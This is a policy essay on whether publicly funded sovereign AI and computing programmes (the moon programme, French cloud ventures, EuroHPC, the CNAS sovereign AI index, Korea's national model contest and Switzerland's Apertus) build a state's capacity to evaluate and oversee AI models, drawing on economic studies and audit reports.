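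In their 2023 working paper, Kantor and Whalley estimated the gain at $1.60 per dollar and called it similar to that of other public spending. The published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), lowers the estimate to 30 cents and describes the effects as modest. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on the exact number, though neither version found that the moon programme did better than ordinary spending.

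Kantor and Whalley say they probably underestimate the spread of technology, because they leave out universities, other countries, everything outside manufacturing and NASA's own research centres. Leaving out the research centres matters most for oversight, because the state's own engineers worked there. Staff numbers in the working paper give some idea of what happened to them. In 1965 NASA had 34,300 employees of its own, and its contractors had 376,700 people on the programme. By 1988 it had about 23,000 of its own and about 29,000 contractors' staff. The state kept two-thirds of its direct workforce and less than a tenth of the contracted one. The difference is striking, but the comparison is limited because the two years' figures come from different compilations, which may not count contractors in the same way, and because NASA never closed.

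During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on military problems. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) assembled data on every invention the office funded and compared later patenting in places and technical fields that had received more or less of this money. They found that the funding set off clusters of invention across the country and increased high-technology businesses and jobs, with effects lasting at least until the 1970s. They attribute this to the advantages firms and inventors gain from being near one another.

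The wartime office also chose capable contractors, so this comparison has the same problem of hidden advantages. American funding continued after 1945, whereas funding in Russia stopped in the 1990s. The Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of American university research until 1970, and its spending may explain some of the persistence.

Kantor argues that the moon programme had narrow effects because it combined existing ideas quickly and produced little new knowledge. That would help explain the contrast with wartime research, but two programmes are too few to test the explanation. Clancy cautions in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that careful studies of a single programme may not represent government research support in general.

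### Effects on the whole economy

A comparison between places cannot detect a benefit that reaches all of them equally. If moon research had improved computers everywhere, the favoured counties and the others would both have gained, leaving the difference between them unchanged. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) avoid this problem in *The Returns to Government R&D* by studying the United States as a whole, without a comparison group. They test whether productivity departed from the path predicted by earlier trends after Congress unexpectedly changed research budgets.

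For this they read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers on 257 large budget changes at five agencies between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 made in response to recessions, inflation or energy shocks, because those events could themselves have affected productivity. Most of the rest had long-term aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

Extra civilian research raised business productivity, but only after eight to fifteen years. An increase that added 1 percent to the government's total stock of research eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent, or about 0.11 percent after excluding the effect of roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time.

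Civilian research makes up about half of the government's research stock, so a 1 percent increase in the civilian part raises output by roughly 0.055 percent. Civilian research capital averages 3.9 percent of GDP. Dividing 0.055 by 0.039 gives about 1.4, so an extra dollar of this capital adds about $1.40 to output each year. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 140 to 210 percent, while an earlier abstract of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent. In a companion paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, they argue that such figures fit earlier estimates for private or total research, though here they are checking their own result.

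These returns are far higher than any Kantor and Whalley found, even though NASA received most of the extra civilian money. The result does not seem to depend on NASA, because the estimate is still 0.11 without its budget. But when Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate civilian and defence research separately and leave out NASA, the estimate becomes too uncertain to mean much. Their results for defence research are inconclusive in every version. They suggest that secrecy may limit the spread of defence research, or that its benefits may take longer than fifteen years to appear.

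Many sovereign technology programmes pay companies to develop a product, which makes them more like defence research than civilian research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in defence budgets went mostly to development, with businesses doing more of the work. Increases in civilian budgets had a particularly lasting effect on research at universities and inside government agencies, and more people earned doctorates in science and engineering. For a state that wants its own experts, where the work is done may matter more than the return on the spending.

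### Skilled people as a stand-in for oversight capacity

None of these studies measures a regulator's ability to carry out inspections. The outcome they measure that comes closest to oversight capacity is the continued presence of skilled people, since a regulator depends on the supply of such people and can hire them more easily where they already live.

A census records where people live and what they studied, but not whom they work for, so a physicist in a former science city who now runs a shop counts the same as one who inspects reactors. Concentrating skilled people does not by itself produce oversight. The Soviet Union, for example, had whole towns of nuclear scientists decades before it had a dedicated nuclear safety inspectorate.

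Skilled people may also stay in the science cities for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. In the 2020 draft, Schweiger and colleagues describe workers there as typically unwilling or unable to move. In their later summary, they tentatively estimate that to reproduce the same concentration of skilled workers today, a government would have to pay them a subsidy of about 150 percent of the local wage.

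American scientists were more mobile than the Russians. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines the Department of Defense's cuts to university research funding, which reached nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Young scientists who had depended on the money were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Universities then trained fewer doctoral students. Engineers who can test AI models are probably more like these Americans than the Russians, because private companies compete to hire them.

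Gross and colleagues also come nearest to measuring a capability the state itself needs. They found that after the cuts, fewer people with doctorates entered the defence industry, and science-based defence patents in the most affected fields rose at first but declined over the long run. A government looking only at the first few years would have concluded that the cuts did no harm. However, those people worked mostly for contractors, and the outcome measured is the state's ability to obtain weapons rather than to judge them.

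Economists have directly measured the competence of officials at tasks simpler than AI oversight. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), compared the prices Russian public bodies paid for the same goods in 16 million purchases. They attributed 39 percent of the variation to the particular officials and organisations doing the buying. A similar study of AI oversight could give several public evaluators the same open-weight model with known faults and count how many each found. It could then test whether evaluators from countries with large technology programmes found more, though there may be too few evaluators for a reliable answer.

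### Cost overruns

The studies above measure benefits, and most include little data on whether programmes cost what their sponsors promised. The largest body of evidence on costs comes from the Danish economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Their 2002 article *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten cost more than their sponsors had forecast, and the average overrun was 28 percent.

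Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects of over twenty types in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report average cost overruns of 120 percent for nuclear power, 73 percent for information technology, 60 percent for aerospace and 1 percent for solar power. Only 8.5 percent of projects met both their budget and their schedule.

The average cost overrun is a poor guide to a single computing project. A project with a budget of 300 million would cost about 520 million with the average overrun for information technology. But the 18 percent of such projects that exceed their budgets by more than half raise that average sharply, because their overruns average 447 percent. Most of the others come much closer to their budgets. A public AI cluster may also be less risky than new software, since the state buys finished chips and installs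 them in repeated units. Flyvbjerg and Gardner give repetition as the main reason why solar projects go well.

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's transport figures. They objected that he measures overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build, when designs are rough and may still grow, and that overruns are much smaller when measured from the signed contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the government commits itself when it decides to build, so that is the right starting point for judging whether ministers had honest figures. They are right for that purpose, but a study of contractors' performance should start from the contract.

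The choice of projects is harder to defend. Flyvbjerg and colleagues included only projects for which they could get reliable cost data, so the sample was not random, and outsiders cannot check the full database. They argued in 2002 that this selection probably made their estimates of cost overruns too low, because well-run projects keep better records. That is plausible but cannot be verified without data on the missing projects.

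An overrun compares spending with a forecast, so it is also different from a sunk cost or a failure. A very expensive programme would have no overrun if its budget were accurate. Concorde would have lost money even if its sponsors had predicted its cost correctly, and a public laboratory that cost twice its budget might still employ its scientists decades later.

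## Official audits of sovereign computing and cloud programmes

Outsiders cannot check most of the records behind Flyvbjerg's cost figures, but public audit offices can read the government's internal accounts and contracts and question the officials responsible. These independent bodies check whether ministries spent money lawfully and whether the spending achieved what ministers said it would.

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, reviewed French AI policy in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). Between March and May 2025 its auditors collected documents from about twenty public bodies and interviewed around fifty people. They sent their provisional findings to the bodies concerned, considered the written replies and held hearings in September. A panel of magistrates then finalised the text. Consulting these bodies makes factual errors less likely,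 but it also gives ministries a chance to argue for milder wording.

Auditors start from a programme's stated objectives, so they can easily miss its by-products. They also tend to review programmes before later benefits appear. An auditor reviewing France's Plan Calcul in 1976 would have recorded the failure of its national computer company. The plan's research institute, now Inria, joined Inesia, France's institute for evaluating AI, in 2025.

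### Quaero, the sovereign clouds and Gaia-X

France and Germany announced Quaero in 2005, and President Jacques Chirac presented it as a European answer to Google and Yahoo. The German government soon left and put about €100 million into a separate programme called Theseus. In March 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million of French aid for Quaero, which was to cost €199 million. The Commission assessed whether the subsidy would distort competition, not whether Europe would get a rival to Google.

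By then Quaero had become a research programme on software for searching text, images and sound. It ended in 2013 without producing a public search engine that could challenge Google. An auditor would call it a failure against the 2005 announcement but could reasonably call it a success against the 2008 research plan.

Quaero also gave a public body practice in testing AI. France's national testing laboratory, the LNE, helped to run common tests of the partners' software, measuring, for example, how well programs answered questions using web pages. The LNE kept testing AI systems after Quaero ended and now belongs to Inesia alongside Inria. The laboratory is much older than Quaero and might have learned to test AI in another project, so Quaero deserves only part of the credit.

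The French sovereign cloud ventures left less behind. The government wanted a French supplier to rent out computing and storage over the internet to ministries and businesses. According to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*, its industrial partners could not agree on a single company, so they set up two in 2012. Orange and Thales founded Cloudwatt, and SFR and Bull founded Numergy. The state put €75 million into each through the Caisse des Dépôts, a public investment institution.

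Neither Cloudwatt nor Numergy found enough customers. According to Cloud Temple's *Sovereign cloud should it be a matter of state*, the two were supposed to reach combined sales of nearly €1 billion in 2017, but Cloudwatt reported about €2 million for 2014. Orange bought out its partners in 2015 and closed Cloudwatt in 2020, and SFR absorbed Numergy.

The state had bought shares in the two companies but did not own their data centres, so it kept no machines or staff once the companies were gone. The €150 million is an upper limit on the loss, because the Caisse des Dépôts may have recovered something for its shares. A search found no official audit of the two ventures, and Cloud Temple sells competing services, so these figures are less reliable than an auditor's would be.

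The government later relied more on certifying private cloud companies. Its 2021 and 2023 cloud policies call for a demanding security certificate, SecNumCloud, which the national cybersecurity agency awards after inspecting a provider. This certification work is much closer to oversight than anything Cloudwatt or Numergy did, but the agency did not grow out of those ventures, since it was founded before them, in 2009.

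France and Germany tried a third approach with Gaia-X, which they launched in 2020. Its founders wanted to set common rules rather than create a single European cloud company. The rules would let customers combine services from several providers, move between them and keep control of their data. Germany supplied much of the public money. It planned to spend nearly €200 million on sixteen demonstration projects, but later funded eleven of them with a little over €100 million.

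Gaia-X produced technical specifications, labels for cloud services, open-source software and some industry data-sharing projects. It did not noticeably reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies, several of which joined the Gaia-X association. The French provider Scaleway left in 2021, complaining about their influence. The specifications and software are public, but the association belongs to its members, and a regulator cannot direct its staff.

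### Clouds that the state runs itself

French ministries have had more success with clouds of their own. The finance ministry runs Nubo and the interior ministry runs Pi. In March 2026, auditors from the Cour des comptes told a parliamentary inquiry, in a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, that the two had cost about €55 million. They were presenting the court's *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), which concluded that France was struggling to meet its ambitions for digital sovereignty.

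The Assemblée nationale inquiry found that ministries responsible for core functions such as policing and taxation keep firm control of where their systems run. Their clouds, Nubo and Pi, gave the state working machines and staff who can run them, for about a third of what it put into Cloudwatt and Numergy. The comparison somewhat favours the ministries, because they had captive users while the two companies had to win customers from Amazon and Microsoft.

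The Health Data Hub shows how a sovereignty goal can hold back a public asset. France committed about €80 million to the platform, which was meant to combine the health records of everyone treated in the country for research, including AI training. It opened early, in April 2020, on an American company's cloud. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, said it could not rule out that American intelligence services would ask for the data. The government promised to move the platform to a European provider within two years but missed the deadline.

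In January 2022 the government stopped seeking permission to copy the main health database to the platform because it expected a refusal. The Cour des comptes found that the platform had run at a reduced pace and that researchers could wait more than six months for data. It criticised officials for focusing on where to store the data without weighing the risk against the medical benefits. In July 2025 the government announced a tender for sovereign hosting, with service due to start in summer 2026.

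| Project | Goal | Public money | Result | What the public kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quaero | A European answer to Google | €99 million of approved French aid | Research, but no rival search engine | Testing experience at the LNE |
| Cloudwatt and Numergy | French cloud suppliers | €150 million | Few customers; Orange and SFR took over | No machines or staff |
| Gaia-X | Common rules for European clouds | A little over €100 million in German project grants | Specifications and data-sharing projects | Published specifications and software |
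| Nubo and Pi | Government control of its own systems | About €55 million | Two working clouds | Machines and operators |
| Health Data Hub | One point of access to health data | About €80 million | Limited use | A public platform |

### The European Court of Auditors

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, criticised the EU's AI plans in a May 2024 report. The EU had aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year for the next decade. The auditors found these targets vague and out of date. Nobody had settled how much each member state should contribute, and the Commission had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed. The estimated gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

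The auditors accepted that the Commission had generally increased its own spending on AI research, but found that it had not attracted much more private money. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the EU underspent by €600 million because its research programme started late in 2021. It also reports 0.65 patent applications per €10 million of funding. Patents are a poor measure of AI research, since many researchers publish their software openly. But the auditors found that the Commission did little to check on projects after they ended, which is when any lasting capacity would appear.

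The auditors were also dissatisfied with the infrastructure the EU had paid for, including facilities where companies can test AI products before selling them. They said these had been slow to get going. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) said they had been fully operational since March 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU is lagging behind US and China in investments in artificial intelligence* reports that the auditors stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2022, so both can be right.

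The same cut-off kept the EU's AI Act, which was not yet final, out of the audit. The auditors therefore examined Europe's spending on AI but not the part of its policy that deals with oversight. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions* (2024) invited the auditors to look at newer initiatives later, which could fill the gap.

The EU aimed to make 20 percent of the world's chips by value by 2030 and planned for an estimated €86 billion of investment, according to Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*. In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was highly unlikely to meet this sovereignty target. The Commission itself forecasts that the EU's share will rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030, according to EUbusiness, which is less than a fifth of the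 increase needed.

The auditors could reach such a firm verdict because the goal was measurable. They also pointed out that the Commission had a limited mandate and that most of the money had to come from member states and companies, so the EU lacked the means to reach its target. The chips strategy is also a poor source of AI inspectors, because its money goes mainly to factories and to engineers who design or make chips.

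### France's AI strategy

France has spent public money on a national AI strategy since 2018. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found that the government set aside €1.5 billion for the first phase, which ran to 2022, and signed grants and contracts worth slightly less than €1.3 billion. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing even these totals because nobody had kept a full account, which limited what the auditors could learn from their right to see internal records.

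Nearly half of the money in the first phase went to research. Four new institutes brought together more than 500 researchers in four years, and more than 4,000 French researchers now work on AI. The government had planned to spend €128 million on university courses below doctoral level but spent none of it.

The first phase included some work close to oversight. One scheme worked on securing and certifying AI systems, and published more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI online. It slowed when its coordinators left, and officials then kept incomplete records of its spending and results. In the RegalIA project, Inria researchers helped PEReN, the Inesia member that analyses digital platforms for regulators.

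For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the government budgeted €1.1 billion, a third less than it had announced. By 30 June 2025 it had paid out only 35 percent of the money it had committed. An advantage of a slow programme is that uncommitted money can still go to something else.

The French government budgeted €36 million for the evaluation and security of AI models through Inesia. This was about 3 percent of the second phase, a much larger share than India initially set aside for safe and trusted AI. By the end of June 2025, however, the government had committed none of the money and had not chosen an agency to handle it. It had committed all the money for the six other schemes in the same part of the budget, mostly for AI chips and energy-saving AI. The delay does not prove neglect, because Inesia had been announced only five months earlier and several of the other schemes took more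 than a year to commit any money. Still, the small share and the late start fit the prestige and visibility theories.

The strategy's most substantial public asset is Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that the national research centre, the CNRS, operates. It opened in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion calculations a second, and extensions raised this to 37 and then 126. The last extension cost about €45 million. Researchers can use it free of charge if they publish their work. An international group used it to train BLOOM, an open-weight language model that the Cour des comptes compares with OpenAI's GPT-3 from the same period. The Cour regrets that nobody turned BLOOM into a product like ChatGPT. But outsiders can still inspect BLOOM, which is rarely possible with a commercial product.

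The government also budgeted €10 million to keep and enlarge the team of engineers who help Jean Zay's users. By mid-2025 it had paid out €1.3 million of this, compared with €39.6 million of the €40 million for new hardware. Part of the difference arises because hardware is paid for at once and staff are paid monthly. But the auditors also found that the government had taken a long time to secure the engineers' jobs, which made the team harder to manage. If engineers had left during the delay, France would have had fewer people to support the users of a machine three times as powerful as before.

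The Cour des comptes also judged the strategy partly by international rankings, reporting that France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. A country's abilities seldom change that much in a year, so the rise is probably due in part to funding announcements or changes in the scoring. Because rankings measure standing, an auditor who relies on them may reward the same visible achievements that sponsors of a prestige programme reward.

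### EuroHPC, AI Factories and gigafactories

Most of Europe's new public supercomputers come from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, which the EU and participating countries set up in 2018. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion. EuroHPC owns its largest machines, and national computing centres run them. It shares ownership of some smaller ones with the host countries. The EU and the host country divide the computing time roughly according to what each has paid. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 and cost about €500 million.

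In 2024 the EU added AI Factories to EuroHPC's duties. These are supercomputing centres with AI chips and staff who help start-ups, companies and researchers use them. EuroHPC had selected nineteen by October 2025. The Cour des comptes considers the engineers at Jean Zay one of the models for the scheme. France's factory is due to use a new machine called Alice Recoque, which was scheduled for completion by the end of 2026. France would then have about 1.2 exaflops of public computing, six times what it had in 2025.

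The next step is the AI gigafactory, with about 100,000 of the latest chips. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories in February 2025. That November, the Cour des comptes warned that carrying out the EU's AI plans still depended on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

The Cour expects private investors to pay for most of the gigafactories, because the French state can no longer afford to. Until now, it says, governments have had to work out how to let companies use public computers, but they will soon have to negotiate access to private computers that they have subsidised. A regulator would then need the original contract to guarantee it a share of the computing time. If it asked for time later, it would be treated like any other customer, and the owners might include companies whose models it wanted to test.

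Oversight is not a prominent purpose of these machines. EuroHPC's systems are open to public bodies, so an inspectorate could apply for time. But AI Factories give priority to start-ups and smaller companies, and the Cour describes France's factory as serving health, aeronautics, energy, defence and mobility. Users already request more than five times the computing available on Jean Zay, and an evaluator without reserved time would have to compete with them.

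The European Court of Auditors also audits EuroHPC every year, in a chapter of its report on the EU's joint undertakings. These audits mainly check whether the accounts are reliable and the payments lawful, so EuroHPC could pass them even if no regulator used its machines.

### Oversight capacity as an audited result

The Cour des comptes comes closest to counting oversight capacity as a result of a sovereign programme. It lists trustworthy AI among the strategy's successes and reports that France was the only EU member of the international network of AI safety institutes that was setting up its own institute. It also notes that France won a role in all five EU competitions for AI testing facilities and leads a project to prepare the laboratories that will check whether products comply with the AI Act.

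These are memberships, contracts and plans. The Cour's assessment of trustworthy AI does not give the number of people who can test a model, the computing time they have or the number of models they have examined. The Cour makes ten recommendations, including a thorough evaluation of the whole policy's results, but does not recommend collecting these figures. The European auditors' summaries of their findings on AI and on microchips do not include them either. Audit offices outside France and the EU institutions may have published them.

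Auditors could produce these figures without new powers. The Cour already had access to all four members of Inesia or to their supervising ministries. It could ask each member how many of its staff had tested an AI model in the past year, how many hours of computing they had used and on which machines, which models they had been allowed to examine, and whether anyone had changed a product or a decision because of the results. The last question matters most, because an institute judged only by the number of its tests could raise its score by running many easy ones.

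## Inventories of sovereign AI projects

Researchers who compile inventories can compare dozens of countries at once, but they have to rely on announcements, contracts and press reports, whereas auditors examine one government at a time and can read its accounts. The Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS published in April 2026 and updated in August, is probably the most detailed inventory. It lists 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union.

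### How CNAS counts

CNAS includes a project in its index only if a government has committed to it through a law, a strategy that names the project, a contract or a grant agreement. The government must also have contributed public money, land, tax credits or computing time worth at least $2 million for an infrastructure project, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. CNAS set these thresholds low so that projects in poorer countries would count. If a government publishes no budget, the researchers look for documents showing how public money or computing reaches the project, and for signs of its size, such as the number of chips.

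The index covers projects that governments outside the United States and China have announced or started since December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one project in January 2023 and 41 new ones in the first half of 2026. Forty percent of the countries have only one project. These counts are minimums. The first edition listed 139 projects, according to consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's co-authors. The index now lists 184, of which 143 date from before 2026, so the researchers must have found at least four older projects after the first edition.

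CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, makes up 59 percent of all projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. These are probably shares of category labels rather than of projects, because CNAS counts a project in every category it belongs to, yet the figures add up to exactly 100. The distinction makes little difference to the overall pattern. Infrastructure's share is also growing, and reached 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026.

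### Announced money and spent money

The ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of the money governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. It copies the amounts from official documents, which often do not specify the category. Planned and actual spending can differ greatly, as the slow payments under France's AI strategy show.

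Another problem is that the entry for Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud probably overstates the project's budget. It lists $3.54 billion for a system with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, or as much as $885,000 per chip, while South Korea expects to pay roughly $290,000 per chip for a newer model. The $3.54 billion also equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced in January 2025 for its whole government digital strategy, so most of it probably pays for other things.

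The totals also understate spending, because projects without a published budget add nothing to them. The ranking of countries therefore partly reflects how openly they announce their spending. It shows where governments have promised large sums, but it is a poor guide to how much computing they have bought or how many staff they have hired.

### Foreign suppliers

More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS inventory have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS's broad definition of a partner includes any supplier whose technology a project could not do without.

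Both shares are probably too low, because many entries leave the supplier blank. For 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputing centre in Spain, the index lists only Spanish and European partners and no chip supplier, but the chips will very likely be American. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April. Countries may be becoming more self-reliant, or new projects may not have chosen their suppliers yet.

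Dependence on foreign suppliers is a serious obstacle to most sovereignty goals but a smaller one to oversight, because an evaluator gets the same test result whether the chips are foreign or domestic. Dependence would still hurt an evaluator if the supplier's government blocked replacement chips.

Of the 25 projects that name the existing model they adapt, 14 use Meta's Llama. But 21 projects now train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Staff on these projects get the practice that absorptive capacity depends on, though their models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

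### No category for oversight

None of the index's three categories is for evaluation or oversight. A public testing laboratory could qualify only if it also ran a computing cluster, trained a model or built a dataset. The rules do accept datasets intended for evaluation, so a national collection of test questions that cost $250,000 would qualify.

The first six entries in the alphabetical list are the Spanish centre, a Korean language model, the Abu Dhabi cloud, a French research computer, a university cluster in South Africa and a Polish supercomputer. None has AI testing or assurance as its stated purpose. These are only six of 184 entries, so there may be exceptions further down the list.

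A project may also involve evaluation even if its entry doesn't list that as a purpose. The entry for the Korean model A.X K1 lists the National Information Society Agency (NIA) as a funder and as the national benchmark evaluator. Anyone who relied on the index's categories would miss this agency. CNAS already records who may use each machine, so it could also record whether a public evaluator has reserved time on it.

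### Korea's contest

The South Korean government needed evaluators because it was choosing among competing models. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. The Korea Times (2025) put the budget for chips, data and staff at around 200 billion won ($136 million). The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained.

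| | Round one, January 2026 | Round two, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests (40 points) | NIA tests 10, thirteen international tests 20, each team's own targets 10 | Artificial Analysis index 25, NIA tests 15 |
| Experts (35 points) | Ten outside specialists | Ten outside specialists |
| Users (25 points) | 49 professional users | 49 professional users 15, 185 members of the public 10 |
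| Eliminated | Naver Cloud, NC AI | Motif Technologies |

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG won the first round with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. Ten experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Professional users, including founders of AI start-ups, tried out websites built with the models.

Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, did well enough on the benchmarks but failed a separate test of independence. The ministry required each team to train its model's weights, the learned settings that determine how a model behaves, from scratch. Naver had taken its encoders, the components that convert images and sound into a form the model can process, from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged. According to a ministry briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's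 Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Naver had disclosed this in its technical report. Naver later replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones played a small part.

The ministry was therefore willing to drop a famous national company for missing the sovereignty goal, which counts against the idea that sponsors always protect their national champions. But the judges were examining where the model came from, and a team that hid its borrowing might have been harder to catch.

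Two teams had left the programme instead of one, so the ministry recruited a replacement, a small company called Motif Technologies. In August its model scored 47 on an index that combines tests of coding, reasoning and other skills, run by the private firm Artificial Analysis. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) gives the other scores as 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif was nevertheless eliminated. Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026) gives the final totals as 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

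This could happen because the index was worth only 25 of the 100 points. Motif's 47 became 11.9 points and LG's 31 became about 8, so a score about 50% higher gave Motif a lead of only four points. LG outscored Motif by about seven points on the other criteria. The ministry said that Motif's model had fallen behind on usability, which is a reasonable criterion for choosing a model that ministries and companies will use, but does not measure danger.

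Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists safety as one of seven areas in the NIA tests, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the agency weighted them equally, safety was worth only about 2 points out of 100. The tests also hardly separated the teams, since the best scored 13.4 out of 15 and the average was 13.05.

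### How independent the judges were

The ministry paid for the models, promoted them and ran the competition. It also set the criteria for both rounds in consultation with the teams, and stressed in August that none had objected. Consulting the teams made the competition fairer, but it would be worrying in a safety inspection, because companies could steer the inspectors away from their models' weaknesses.

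Some observers suspected that a team had tuned its model to the published tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not change any scores (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, a Korean account of the ministry's briefing). Artificial Analysis, a private firm, thus supplied a quarter of the marks and also checked whether its own test had been fair. The ministry's experts reviewed the firm's answer, but they do not seem to have had a separate method for detecting this kind of tuning.

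At first the ministry also withheld the companies' scores, saying publication could harm the companies. After public criticism, it released the top score in each category on 20 August. It published the rest a week later, after Motif demanded them and the other teams agreed. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards.

### Korea's result and its legacy

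Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), citing ministry figures, reports that the best Korean model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for the leader. That is about 75 percent of the leader's score, well short of 95 percent. The ministry still plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, and The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the first services built on the models are about to open.

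Motif's score was the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, but leading models improve so quickly that the government has started a second programme. From March 2027 it will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes the aim as competing with the leading Chinese open models. Of this money, 3.9 trillion won is for chips and the remaining 800 billion won is for training data, so none is set aside for evaluation. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes academics who doubt that anyone will use the contest's models if the new programme succeeds.

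The contest left several usable resources. SK Telecom published A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone inspect and modify it. The NIA has a set of Korean-language tests and experience running them. The chips provide no lasting capacity because the government mostly leases them, at about 40 billion won per team for the current six months. The ten outside experts went back to their companies and universities.

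Most of the engineers work for companies, but one team, NC AI's, included ETRI, a state research institute, which began work on a model with around 100 billion parameters. Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of ETRI, so when the ministry dropped NC AI, ETRI staff who had worked on a large model could move to the institute without changing employer. The drawback is that ETRI was competing in a national contest while housing the body that tests the country's models for safety.

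The contest also gave the state unusual access to developers' records. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, all after their release, and that Korea has no legal channel for inspecting a model earlier. The contest's experts, however, read training logs, which the companies allowed because they wanted the government's chips. This access came with the subsidy, so it covers only the subsidised companies and excludes ChatGPT, which about 91 percent of Korean users of AI apps used in October, according to 안 (2026), in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*.

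The Institute opened in November 2024, seven months before the contest, so it would have existed without it. Its first published evaluation was of a model by Kakao, which had applied unsuccessfully to the contest. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kakao's model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on safety. Both foreign models were more than a year old by then. A harder comparison would have been more informative, though the choice of models does not prove favouritism.

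### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, and the national supercomputing centre released Switzerland's national model, Apertus, in September 2025. They trained it from scratch in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which few developers do.

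Apertus was meant to be a model that Swiss institutions could control and check, and it meets that goal better than most sovereign projects meet theirs. It is far from the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino could use it without sending the documents to a foreign company.

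For oversight, Apertus is most useful as a model to learn from. Researchers can trace a bad answer back to the training data, which they cannot do with a commercial model, and the people who built it work for public institutions. Switzerland still has no automatic right to examine other developers' models. The universities and the supercomputing centre existed long before Apertus, so the project added experience to capacity Switzerland already had.

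### The UAE's clusters

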